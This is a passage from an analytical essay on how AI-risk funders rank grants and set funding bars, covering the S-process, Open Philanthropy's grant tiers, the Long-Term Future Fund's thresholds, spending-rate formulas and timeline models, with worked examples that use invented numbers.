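*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* applies the same idea to kinds of work instead of individual grants. Fifty people with experience in AI alignment valued various outcomes relative to one extra technical safety researcher from a programme like MATS. The median respondent valued a researcher as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, and valued improving US policy on AI by "5 percentage points" at $8.1 million, or about 65 researchers.

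A funder could use such a rate to compare the policy group with the fellowship. Under the invented assumptions used earlier, $5 million would pay for 100 fellows, and 25 of them would become researchers because of the programme. The policy group has a 2% chance of success and would deserve 30% of the credit, so the grant has a 0.6% chance of making the difference. If its law counts as a five-point improvement, the grant is worth about 0.4 researchers. The two grants would be equally good if the law were worth about 4,200 researchers.

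Some readers found the survey's rate far too low. One objected that the United States can bind all the leading AI companies, and that respondents were "massively overrating" their own community relative to the US government. Another thought the five points were so badly defined that any clarification would change the answer wildly. The survey presents its numbers only as a very rough starting point.

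The value of a researcher was also hard to apply to a real grant. A commenter familiar with MATS reported that adding one person to a cohort cost only $20,000 to $25,000. Expansion may be less of a bargain than this suggests, because respondents had valued a typical graduate, and another commenter replied that the person admitted with extra money would usually be weaker. Many fellows had also spent hundreds of hours learning about the field beforehand, partly at other funders' expense.

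### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (short for "simulation process") accounts for this difference between the typical grant and the next dollar. Each evaluator, called a recommender, draws a curve for every group they want to fund. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the group has already received, and it can never rise. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it is to let that person direct the next dollar.

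A computer program then simulates the spending. In a simplified version, it gives each portion of the budget to the recommender with the highest remaining value on the funder's curves, and that recommender's own curves determine which group receives it. The recommenders review the result, discuss their disagreements and adjust their curves. The funder can also make changes before setting the final amounts.

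Suppose a funder has $5 million for the policy group and the fellowship. Ana is enthusiastic about the policy group and likes the fellowship. Ben thinks the policy group will achieve nothing. The invented numbers below show how much each person values each successive million.

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the policy group | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana on the fellowship | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
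| Ben on the policy group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the fellowship | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Funder on money directed by Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Funder on money directed by Ben | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The five highest values on the funder's two curves are 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, so Ana and Ben take turns, and Ana directs 3 million of the 5 million.

| Portion of the budget | Directed by | Goes to | Values compared |
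|---|---|---|---|
| First million | Ana | Policy group | 10 against 6 |
| Second million | Ben | Fellowship | 9 against 0 |
| Third million | Ana | Policy group | 7 against 5 |
| Fourth million | Ben | Fellowship | 8 against 0 |
| Fifth million | Ana | Fellowship | 4 against 3 |

The policy group receives $2 million and the fellowship $3 million. If the funder had allocated the money using the average of Ana's and Ben's curves, the policy group would have received only $1 million, because Ben's zeros would have halved Ana's numbers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this difference. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022), the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about.

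The program never compares Ana's 10 with Ben's 9, so they don't need a common unit. But Ana still has to decide how a law compares with a group of trained researchers, and the funder has to decide how much to trust her judgment.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the choice of recommenders can matter. Six recommenders worked in a main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The fund had expected the fairness and freedom tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the fairness track directed $1.8 million and the freedom track $13.99 million. The freedom track supplied nearly all of the about $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, while the main track supplied only $46,000. The main track supplied $1.42 million of the $1.5 million recommended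 for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project.

The 2025 round also included a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose curves were an average of everyone else's. It directed $3.58 million, including most of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a safety research group. No track had given FAR AI more than $170,000. A simulated recommender like this can support groups that many people like but few would rank first.

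AI received 86% of the recommended money and biosecurity 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The S-process can therefore divide a budget between causes without estimating how much risk the grants to each would remove. But the split also depends on who applied and whom the funder chose as recommenders, so it is weak evidence that AI deserves twelve times as much as biosecurity.

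A recommender in the 2026 round describes several problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*. One experienced colleague had drawn curves on which no group could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when challenged. (A commenter who may have been that colleague thought the curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism as a whole.) A mistake like this can move a lot of money. If Ana had carelessly drawn her curve for the policy group so that it reached zero after the first $1 million, the group would have received $1 million instead of $2 million.

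The critic also thought recommenders paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures, the main foundation behind Coefficient Giving, would fund a group anyway. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, and the critic thought this was far too little for about 200 applications. The fund's operator replied that recommenders only had to skim most applications and form opinions on 50. The process takes five months from deadline to decision, although the fund had approved more than $8 million in faster grants that April and May. Even so, the critic guessed that the fund's decisions achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

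### The team that compared strategies

In 2023, Open Philanthropy set up a cause prioritization team for global catastrophic risks to make these comparisons more rigorous. It told applicants that the team would look for new areas to fund, compare existing ones, help programme staff with research questions, and advise leaders on strategy, including where to set the bar for funding. To compare areas, the team would review past grants, vet theories of change, and develop proxies for reductions in risk that nobody could measure directly.

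The team was a few months old when its leader, Jason Schukraft, described its work in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question session. It was making many rough estimates across different areas and running several projects to compare AI grants with biosecurity grants. The results depended heavily on worldview assumptions, and Open Philanthropy had no agreed view on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft suggested surveying senior staff regularly to see how much their answers differed.

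Open Philanthropy closed the team in mid-2025 without a public announcement. Gooen, who had taken part in both of Sempere's experiments, raised the closure in an online discussion in February 2026. The person who had led the team in its last year replied that it "never really achieved product-market fit". Programme teams had broad remits, more subject expertise and better contacts, so a separate team had less to add than in global health, where researchers can learn a new literature and build a quantitative model. Senior leaders concluded that the team was not on track to answer their most important questions and that its staff could do more good elsewhere.

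As of October 2023, most of the team had been working on global health less than a year earlier, which may have made this harder. But they would have had trouble comparing AI with biosecurity even with more expertise, because familiarity with either field doesn't settle how likely each catastrophe is. Little of the team's work is public, so outsiders can't judge whether its estimates were poor or whether leaders had no use for them.

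Most of the staff moved to other parts of the organisation, and programme teams continued to assess grants. The capacity-building team, for example, had long reviewed a grantee's record whenever a grant came up for renewal. The former leader described grantmaking on catastrophic risk as in practice close to research, and said leaders were considering other ways to answer their strategic questions. But a second group, which had studied broad questions about worldviews, also wound down in late 2025 when its members left for other jobs. That left the division with little capacity for research separate from grantmaking. Gooen thought this would limit ambitious comparisons in particular, since they probably need a team and it was unclear who else would attempt them.

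### Would more modelling change decisions?

Some outsiders wanted Open Philanthropy to do much more modelling. *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* (2024) pointed out that the funder had spent $828 million on reducing global catastrophic risks without publishing a detailed model of their size. The questioner wanted models that would estimate the probability of losing a given share of the population or of economic output in a year. One reader mentioned Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, but the questioner objected that Carlsmith had guessed the probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a model. Another reader thought Open Philanthropy might have unpublished models, which the questioner expected to be simple.

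Such a model is worth building only if it could change a grant. In the earlier comparison, the policy group and the equipment were equally cost-effective if the existential risk from AI was 12.5%. A model that raised the funder's estimate from 5% to 8% would not change the ranking, while one that raised it from 10% to 15% would reverse it. Even then, the funder would have to trust the model more than its staff's direct guesses, and a model of an unprecedented event also relies on many guesses.

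Zabel argued in 2022 that more evaluation of any kind would rarely change her team's decisions. The team already knew most of its grantees, and a funder learns much less from its fifth review of an organisation than from its first. Money was also plentiful, so most of what the team wanted to fund would pass the bar for funding. Decisions about grants near the bar took the most time but mattered least, because such a grant is worth about as much as whatever else the money would buy. Zabel also worried that a team that relied on measurements would favour projects with impressive numbers over better ones.

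This is a good argument against spending another week on a close decision, but a weaker one against comparing whole programmes. After its assets fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy could no longer count on having enough money for everything that looked good. If the best tenth of grants achieve ten times as much per dollar as the worst, moving $1 million from the worst to the best has the same benefit as making another $9 million of grants like the worst, provided the best grantees can use the extra money equally well. A funder therefore needs to know which grants are best and which are worst, even if all of them pass the bar.

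Other critics wanted better procedures more than better models. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had closed after the main funders declined to fund it, looked at the careers of staff who made AI safety grants at five large funders. None of these staff appeared to have made grants at a mainstream foundation. The critic urged the funders to hire people who had, to score applications on written rubrics, and to explain in writing whenever they overrode a score.

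One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase the targets. If a rubric gave points for meetings with congressional staff, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic replied that the rubric could score the quality of the meetings too. Another grantmaker had once favoured measuring every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe (100 to a basis point), but later decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. The critic thought even a rough order of magnitude would be better than no number.

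The critic had an obvious stake, but written criteria would help funders treat applicants consistently and let rejected groups see why they lost. Experience at a mainstream foundation is less likely to help with the main difficulty. A grantmaker who funds homeless shelters can count how many people have a bed and learn over the years which applications to trust. The critic acknowledged that AI governance offers almost no such feedback, so an experienced grantmaker would also have to guess how much a law reduces the risk.

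### Testing judgment against models

Sempere's experiments show that quick judgments can be badly inconsistent, but one person can also get very different results from a model. Sempere estimated how much GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, reduced existential risk by helping AI companies make better decisions. The inputs were a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind, and an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it would go well. Sempere got a reduction of 8.1 basis points from these figures, then 52 after replacing them with ranges and revising some of them.

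The first set of inputs actually gives 16.2 basis points (12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points). Sempere seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. Readers can find and correct this error because every step is written out. If a fund manager makes a similar mistake when scoring GovAI at 4, readers can't find it. This makes models easier to improve, but it isn't evidence that using them leads to better grants.

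To find out, a funder could ask experienced grantmakers to rank a set of applications in their usual way and a separate team to rank the same applications with explicit models. Neither group would see the other's ranking. The funder would then take pairs of applications that the two methods ranked in opposite orders and fund both. Several years later, judges who didn't know the rankings would decide which project in each pair had achieved more. If one method was right in 60% of the disagreements, the funder would need about 190 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that it was better.

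The judges would still have to rely on proxies, such as whether a company adopted a safety method, and they might favour the models if the models had counted the same proxies. But the test would at least show which method better predicts observable steps.

Neither Sempere's experiments nor Open Philanthropy's scored predictions make this comparison. The experiments measured whether people agreed with themselves and with one another, but didn't check their answers against later results. The predictions had known outcomes, but no model had forecast the same events. The closure of the prioritization team is evidence about which kind of work its leaders found useful, but they published no comparison of the grants each approach would have chosen.

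## Setting the bar from the budget and the pace of spending

After ranking grants by cost-effectiveness, a funder still has to decide where to stop. One method is to fund grants from the top down until the money runs out, then use the cost-effectiveness of the last grant funded as the bar. Later applications have to be at least as cost-effective.

### From a ranking to a bar

Suppose the funder with $5 million receives requests from five projects, totaling $7 million. The AI policy group wants $2 million. The first million would pay for its core staff and the second for extra events and travel. The funder thinks the second million would achieve much less, so it ranks each million separately. The ranking and the costs are invented.

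| Rank | Grant | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI policy group, first million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | New safety organisation | $1 million | $2 million |
| 3 | Pandemic equipment | $2 million | $4 million |
| 4 | Fellowship | $1 million | $5 million |
| 5 | AI policy group, second million | $1 million | $6 million |
| 6 | Video series | $1 million | $7 million |

The fellowship is the last project the budget covers, so it sets the bar. With the same projects but a budget of $4 million, the equipment would set the bar, and with $7 million, the video series would.

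If the funder had treated the policy group's request as a single grant and ranked it first, the policy group, the safety organisation and the equipment would have used up the budget. The fellowship would have received nothing, even though the funder considers it better value than the policy group's second million.

The funder can rank grants with any of the scoring methods in the previous section, without saying how much risk each one removes. But applications arrive all year, and a funder that spends everything on the first batch can't pay for a better project in the next, so it has to guess what will arrive. One way is to rank the grants of the last year or two and see how far down the list next year's budget would have reached.

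### Open Philanthropy's ranking of its own grants

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the funders connected with it stopped paying for work that Open Philanthropy also supported. Shares in Meta, the source of much of Good Ventures' wealth, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It called these grants longtermist because they aim to improve the long-term future. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass any new bar.

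The pause ended around the turn of the year, after an exercise that Karnofsky described in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Each team's head ranked the grants the team had made in the previous 18 months. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads, and the merged list also included some grants by the FTX funders. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuitions. For some large grants, staff ranked the first million or so separately from the rest.

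The instructions were roughly to rank one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of them. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar was a better rule. A funder that could make only one grant might choose a $10 million grant over a $50,000 grant that does slightly more good per dollar. But a funder filling a budget should take the small grant first, because it leaves almost all the money for other things. Karnofsky suspected that most staff had ranked by impact per dollar anyway.

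Staff then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital for this work had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist grants would eventually receive 30% to 50% of all its funding, compared with about 30% until then. They divided the ranked list into tiers and calculated how much it would cost to fund everything in each tier and the tiers above it. They agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

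| Tier | New policy | Share of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending in the previous 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or better | Fund | About 40% |
| 5 | Fund under conditions | About 30% |
| Below 5 | Do not fund | About 30% |

Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the past spending would have passed the new bar. The bar had gone up because there were now more good projects that nobody else would fund. He did not conclude that the other 45% had gone to bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise. If good applications grow from $150 million to $250 million, a funder with a fixed budget of $100 million goes from funding two-thirds of them to funding 40%.

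For a funder comparing strategies, the most important step was merging the lists. Each team head had ranked grants within one field, and only the merged list ranked biosecurity grants against AI grants. That order depended on the views of the team heads and Karnofsky, so the exercise had all the difficulties of comparing very different projects.

Open Philanthropy also had no numerical bar. It told its grantmakers to fund anything at least as cost-effective as the weaker grants in tier 4, and relied on them to know some of those grants. Applicants who had never seen those grants could not tell what the bar was.

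### Why Karnofsky started from the budget

Karnofsky thought that in theory a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including grants it has yet to discover, and then fund anything better than the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had made and seen several attempts at this, but none had produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to follow when they conflicted with his informal judgment. He thought a useful version would take far more work, and he preferred that staff spend that time finding and assessing grants.

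This choice made sense while applicants were waiting for a pause to end. It is harder to defend as a permanent policy, because the funder now expects to give about $1 billion a year, and a method that improved those grants by 1% would be worth $10 million a year.

### Requests to publish the tiers

Several readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the list. One pointed out that global health funders say openly which programmes pass their bar, and argued that with a public list, founders would know what to build and other funders could see which gaps to fill. Another replied that a public list would create first-tier and second-tier organisations, because people would apply a grant's tier to the whole organisation without seeing most of the information behind that tier.

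The first reader answered that Open Philanthropy could leave out names and exact amounts. People from Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and the Atlas Fellowship volunteered to have their own tiers published, even if these were poor. The person from Atlas later withdrew the suggestion, expecting other readers to misinterpret the tiers. Someone else jokingly offered to do the same for any organisation they might found in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". Relying on volunteers does carry this risk, because a list made up mostly of grantees with good tiers would make the bar look higher than it is.

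Readers also raised practical objections. One counted about 142 grants in the period, so Open Philanthropy might have had to contact more than 100 grantees, some of whom would dispute their tier. Another guessed that a typical tier was accurate only to within one step, because the exercise was quick and was meant to sort grants near the bar. If so, a grant in tier 5 might have belonged in tier 4, the difference between conditional and firm support.

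### The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from -5 to +5 and has published the average score an application needs for funding. This threshold was about 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023.

That month the Long-Term Future Fund explained to donors what their money would buy. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linch Zhang then drew applications at random from different parts of the list, and Zhang turned them into fictional but representative grants. The table gives one example of what the fund would add at each level of fundraising.

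| Raised for six months | Threshold | Example of an additional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science graduate to study how advanced AI models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
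| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers don't find especially useful |

Returning to the old threshold of 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million every six months. The fund had never spent that much in six months under that threshold, because it used to receive fewer and weaker applications. As with Open Philanthropy, the bar rose partly because there was more to fund.

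Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who cared about the field and showed some ability, but whose proposal the managers did not find compelling. The typical application of this kind would have just passed a bar of 2.0 and just failed a bar of 2.5, so whether the applicant got a grant depended on the month they applied.

The scores are less informative higher up the list because managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would pass, and scored it less carefully once it was clearly above or below the threshold. The examples near 2.5 are therefore more reliable than those at $100,000, where some managers would not have funded any biosecurity work.

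The Long-Term Future Fund published another set of borderline cases in November 2023 and a third later. The third listed nine fictionalised grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. The smallest was $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret, and the largest was $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour. One reader complained that the list didn't show which ones the fund had accepted. This matters little to a donor, since an extra dollar would pay for something like these grants either way, though an applicant would learn more from seeing the decisions.

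The fund did not save money from one year to the next. If donors gave more than expected, it lowered the threshold or looked for more applicants, and if they gave little, it raised the threshold. Its managers thought that donors should decide when to give, and that donors and large foundations could invest unspent money better than the fund could.

By 2026 the fund was closing and had to distribute all its remaining money. EA Funds expected to do this without lowering the bar much. Some of the fund's managers plan to continue at the ARM Fund, which uses the same scale and a similar threshold. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team, and Giving What We Can does not think its assessment of the old fund applies to the new one.

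### How much to spend each year

A fund that spends what it receives can take its budget as given. A foundation with a large endowment has to choose a budget, and that choice sets the bar. The simplest plan is to spend the same amount every year until the capital is gone:

**Annual spending as a share of initial capital = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)**

Here r is the yearly return after inflation and T is the number of years the money has to last. To pay out S dollars t years from now, a foundation needs S ÷ (1 + r)^t today, because the money grows in the meantime. Adding up these amounts for T years gives S × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) ÷ r. Setting that equal to the initial capital gives the formula.

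| Years the money has to last | Share spent each year at a 5% return | Annual budget from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $2.31 billion |
| 10 | 13.0% | $1.30 billion |
| 20 | 8.0% | $802 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $548 million |
| Forever | 5.0% | $500 million |

Karnofsky used the figures for 20 and 50 years and concluded that the choice between them did not make a huge difference. Under the new bar, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its longtermist spending before being on course to use up the capital in 20 years. At a 5% return, that implies it planned to spend about 4% of it a year at first.

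It left room for this because it expected the number of good projects to grow faster than its capital for a few years. A funder in that position can start with a smaller budget and increase it over time. If the budget is to grow by 10% a year for 20 years while the capital earns 5%, the first year's share is about 3.3% instead of 8.0%. A funder that spent 8.0% from the start would accept weaker projects now than some it would have to turn down later.

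Good Ventures' founders want to give their money away within their lifetimes, and Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the foundation's spending was approaching the level this requires. But that level depends on how much money the foundation has, and according to Coefficient Giving, its available assets grew by roughly 50% in the two years to December 2025. Spending the same percentage of those assets would therefore fund roughly 50% more than it did two years earlier.

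### If the danger is close

The formula treats a dollar spent in year 19 as just as useful as one spent now. That is wrong if AI may cause a catastrophe, or become safe, long before then. Money left over after either happens is worthless to a funder concerned only with this risk.

Suppose each doubling of a year's spending produces the same additional benefit, and each year there is a 10% chance that it will be too late to help from the next year on. The best plan is then to spend 10% of the remaining capital every year, or 25% if the chance is 25%. Under these assumptions, the return on investment doesn't affect the best share to spend. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also gives the funder more money later, so each extra dollar adds less benefit then, and the two effects cancel out.

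*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presented an early model of this kind, which compared different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If AGI was likely within about a decade, the best plan in the model was to spend 5% a year for that decade. If the median date was a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

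*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, in which a single funder pays for safety research and for influence over the people who build AI. Both accumulate over time but can go out of date. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and later ones add little again. The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030, according to the model. Where the paper's figures are inconsistent, the table shows a range.

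| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

In the hard case, the funder has to do a great deal before it reaches the steep part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, the funder should save until it can afford this, but if AGI is expected by 2030, there is no time to save. The pace of spending also matters more when AGI is close. At medium difficulty, the best schedule scored 39% higher than spending a constant 4% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, and 12% higher if it was 2050.

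Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk and concluded that they should spend at least 5%. Those percentages are now mainly of historical interest. They assumed about $4 billion of capital for AI safety, initially growing by 20% a year, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders less than a month before FTX collapsed. They also held the rate of diminishing returns constant and accounted only crudely for research that others would fund.

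Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and suggests that the best date to prepare for may depend on what resources a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for the earliest date, while funders may achieve more by preparing for a somewhat later one. If little time is left, funders may be unable to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because organisations need years to hire and train people. A later date would also give funders more opportunity to pay for AI systems to do safety research under human control.

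This argument depends on how much money a funder has. A funder with $50 billion would struggle to spend it usefully by 2027, but a funder with $5 million could give it all to existing groups this year. The whole field may struggle to absorb larger sums, but that gives the smaller funder much less reason to save.

### If new donors arrive

Funders also have to consider how much others will give later. An essay from The Counterfactual reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity and that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In its case for the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending.

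Only part of this would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 scenario model, starts with about $311 billion of assets and estimates how much donors could sell, how much they would give and which causes they would choose. The model, which is explicitly not a forecast, arrives at $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, with a jump in 2028 in the amount donors can sell.

Past donors have also given more slowly than these estimates assume. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* said that wealthy Americans had typically given 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year, even after public campaigns for them to give more, while Ransohoff's estimates imply about 10%. At 1.5%, the $311 billion in the scenario model would produce about $4.7 billion a year for all causes, less than the model's figure for AI safety alone.

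If the money does come, a dollar given now is worth more than one given later. Suppose the field spends $1 billion this year and $5 billion in 2029, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending that year. A donor who waits until 2029 would have to multiply their money by five to do as much good.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30% to 50%. It accepts that AI investments could bring very high returns, but points out that the future donors already own AI companies. If AI shares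 rise fivefold, those donors will be five times richer too. A donor who holds the same shares and waits will have no larger a fraction of the field's total wealth, and will have missed the years when few others were giving.

The argument is weaker for a donor whose savings are not in AI. If AI shares crash, the new donors will have much less to give, and a fund invested in other assets could support good projects that nobody else can afford. Keeping some money in reserve is a kind of insurance against a crash, but that money will do much less good if the decisive years come first.

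In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and planned to give more in 2025 to avoid repeating the mistake with Anthropic donors. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or that its employees might prefer to fund other things.

Early grants can also make later ones more useful. If a new organisation takes three years to learn to spend $10 million a year well, someone has to fund it before the large donors arrive. Ransohoff argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough such organisations exist in time, and EA Funds calls for a surge in early-stage AI grants on this basis. EA Funds was also raising money for the Transformative AI Fund, which makes such grants. The fund has about $1 million to start with and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000.

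### When staff time runs out before money

Coefficient Giving is already spending faster. In 2025 it expected to make well over $500 million in grants on catastrophic risks, more than 60% above 2024 (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*). It expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, which would be up to double the 2025 amount. The largest increase for which there are figures was in technical AI safety, where its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explains that more capable AI models had made experimental safety research easier, so there was more worth funding.

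Coefficient Giving now considers a shortage of people, not money, its biggest constraint. A bar based only on value per dollar is incomplete, because every grant also takes a grantmaker's time. Suppose a $5 million renewal is 10% better than the bar and takes 20 hours to check. It gains the equivalent of $500,000, or $25,000 per hour. A $1 million grant to a new organisation is twice as good as the bar, but takes 200 hours because the grantmaker has to help find a founder. It gains the equivalent of $1 million, or $5,000 per hour. On these invented numbers, the grantmaker should do the renewal first, unless the new organisation is likely to grow. If it could soon use $10 million a year equally well, the same 200 hours would eventually gain $10 million a year.

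Berger describes the same choice at Coefficient Giving. Many of its best grants were far above the bar, but became possible only after staff recruited a founder or practically started the organisation themselves. Because some teams will concentrate on such work, he warned in March 2026 that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. He would accept this in exchange for faster growth later.

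### How a bar moves with money

Global health funders publish their bars as numbers, which makes it easier to see how available funding affects the bar. GiveWell sets its threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything above it. When its expected funding grew in 2026, it could therefore lower the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark.

A threshold set this way depends on an accurate fundraising forecast. In April 2023 GiveWell's median projection was that donors other than Open Philanthropy would give it $421 million in 2024, but they gave $307 million. When donations fall short of the forecast, some programmes above the threshold go unfunded, and the real bar is higher than the announced one.

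More money doesn't always lower the bar by much. Although Good Ventures' assets had grown by about half, Coefficient Giving lowered its health bar only from about 2,100 to 2,000 times in December 2025, partly because it had found new programmes good enough to absorb the extra spending. Seven months later, it cut the bar to 1,000 times, relying mainly on money it did not yet have.

Coefficient Giving gave several reasons for spending that money in advance. Saving a life will probably cost more once many donors are competing for the same programmes, and charities need time to expand. It also expects that AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. This possible wealth is a reason to spend health money sooner, and the danger of AI is a reason to do the same with safety money.

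But the assets behind the forecast are extremely volatile, and the funder admits that the money may never arrive. If it doesn't, the funder would have to raise its bar again and stop supporting some programmes it had encouraged to grow. After raising its longtermist bar in 2023, Open Philanthropy expected to end support for more grantees than usual, though it said it generally gave them time to plan.

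### When the last grant is not worth making

The budget method ranks grants against each other, but it can't show whether the last one funded is worth its cost. With $7 million, the funder in the first example would pay for the video series even if the videos achieved almost nothing, because it would have money left after funding the better grants. The Long-Term Future Fund refused any grant it considered harmful on balance, however much money it had, but that rule still allows an expensive grant that does a tiny amount of good.

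The method also treats the size of the budget as fixed. Open Philanthropy assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of its funds and ranked only longtermist grants, so the ranking could not show whether that share was right. The tiers would not have shown whether its weakest AI grant did less good than its weakest health grant. The same funder could detect such a gap in health. In 2026 it calculated that its new bar was equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell was still turning down programmes just below 6 times, so it increased its support for GiveWell's recommendations.

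Funders without a common unit can make a rougher version of this comparison by showing one another the grants they only just fund or only just reject. Suppose a second funder with the same ranking but only $4 million has to turn down the fellowship, while a funder with $7 million pays for the video series. Both would agree that moving $1 million from the videos to the fellowship is an improvement. The Long-Term Future Fund's fictional grants let donors make a similar comparison, and the fund told them to give elsewhere if they thought another organisation would make better use of an extra dollar.

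A single funder can check its list by writing the best alternative use of the money beside the last grant it would make. The alternative might be another funder's rejected application, next year's applicants, or a health programme that saves a year of healthy life for $100. If the grant is worse than any of these, the funder should stop higher up the list, even if that leaves money unspent.

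## Setting the bar as a price per unit of risk

A funder can also state its bar as a price, the most it will pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. With a price, it can refuse a poor grant even when it has money left, which a bar based on its budget doesn't allow. Other funders can compare the price with their own. But the funder then has to estimate how many basis points of risk each grant removes, which it wouldn't have to do if it only ranked grants.

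Published prices range from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions, partly because people were answering different questions. NunoSempere, who reviewed many of them, distinguishes what a reduction in risk is worth to society, what price would make it as good a use of money as the best global health grants, and how cheaply a funder can buy it.

NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a waste.

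Suppose project A lowers existential risk for $30 million per basis point and project B for $300 million. If a basis point is worth $65 billion to society, and a price of $4 billion per basis point would match the best health grants, both projects cost far less than either amount. But $300 million buys ten basis points from project A, if it can grow that much, and only one from project B. A funder choosing between risk grants therefore needs to know the cheapest reduction it can buy.

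### What a reduction is worth to society

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for safety rules to a package that includes protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points.

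With a world population of up to 9 billion, an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations.

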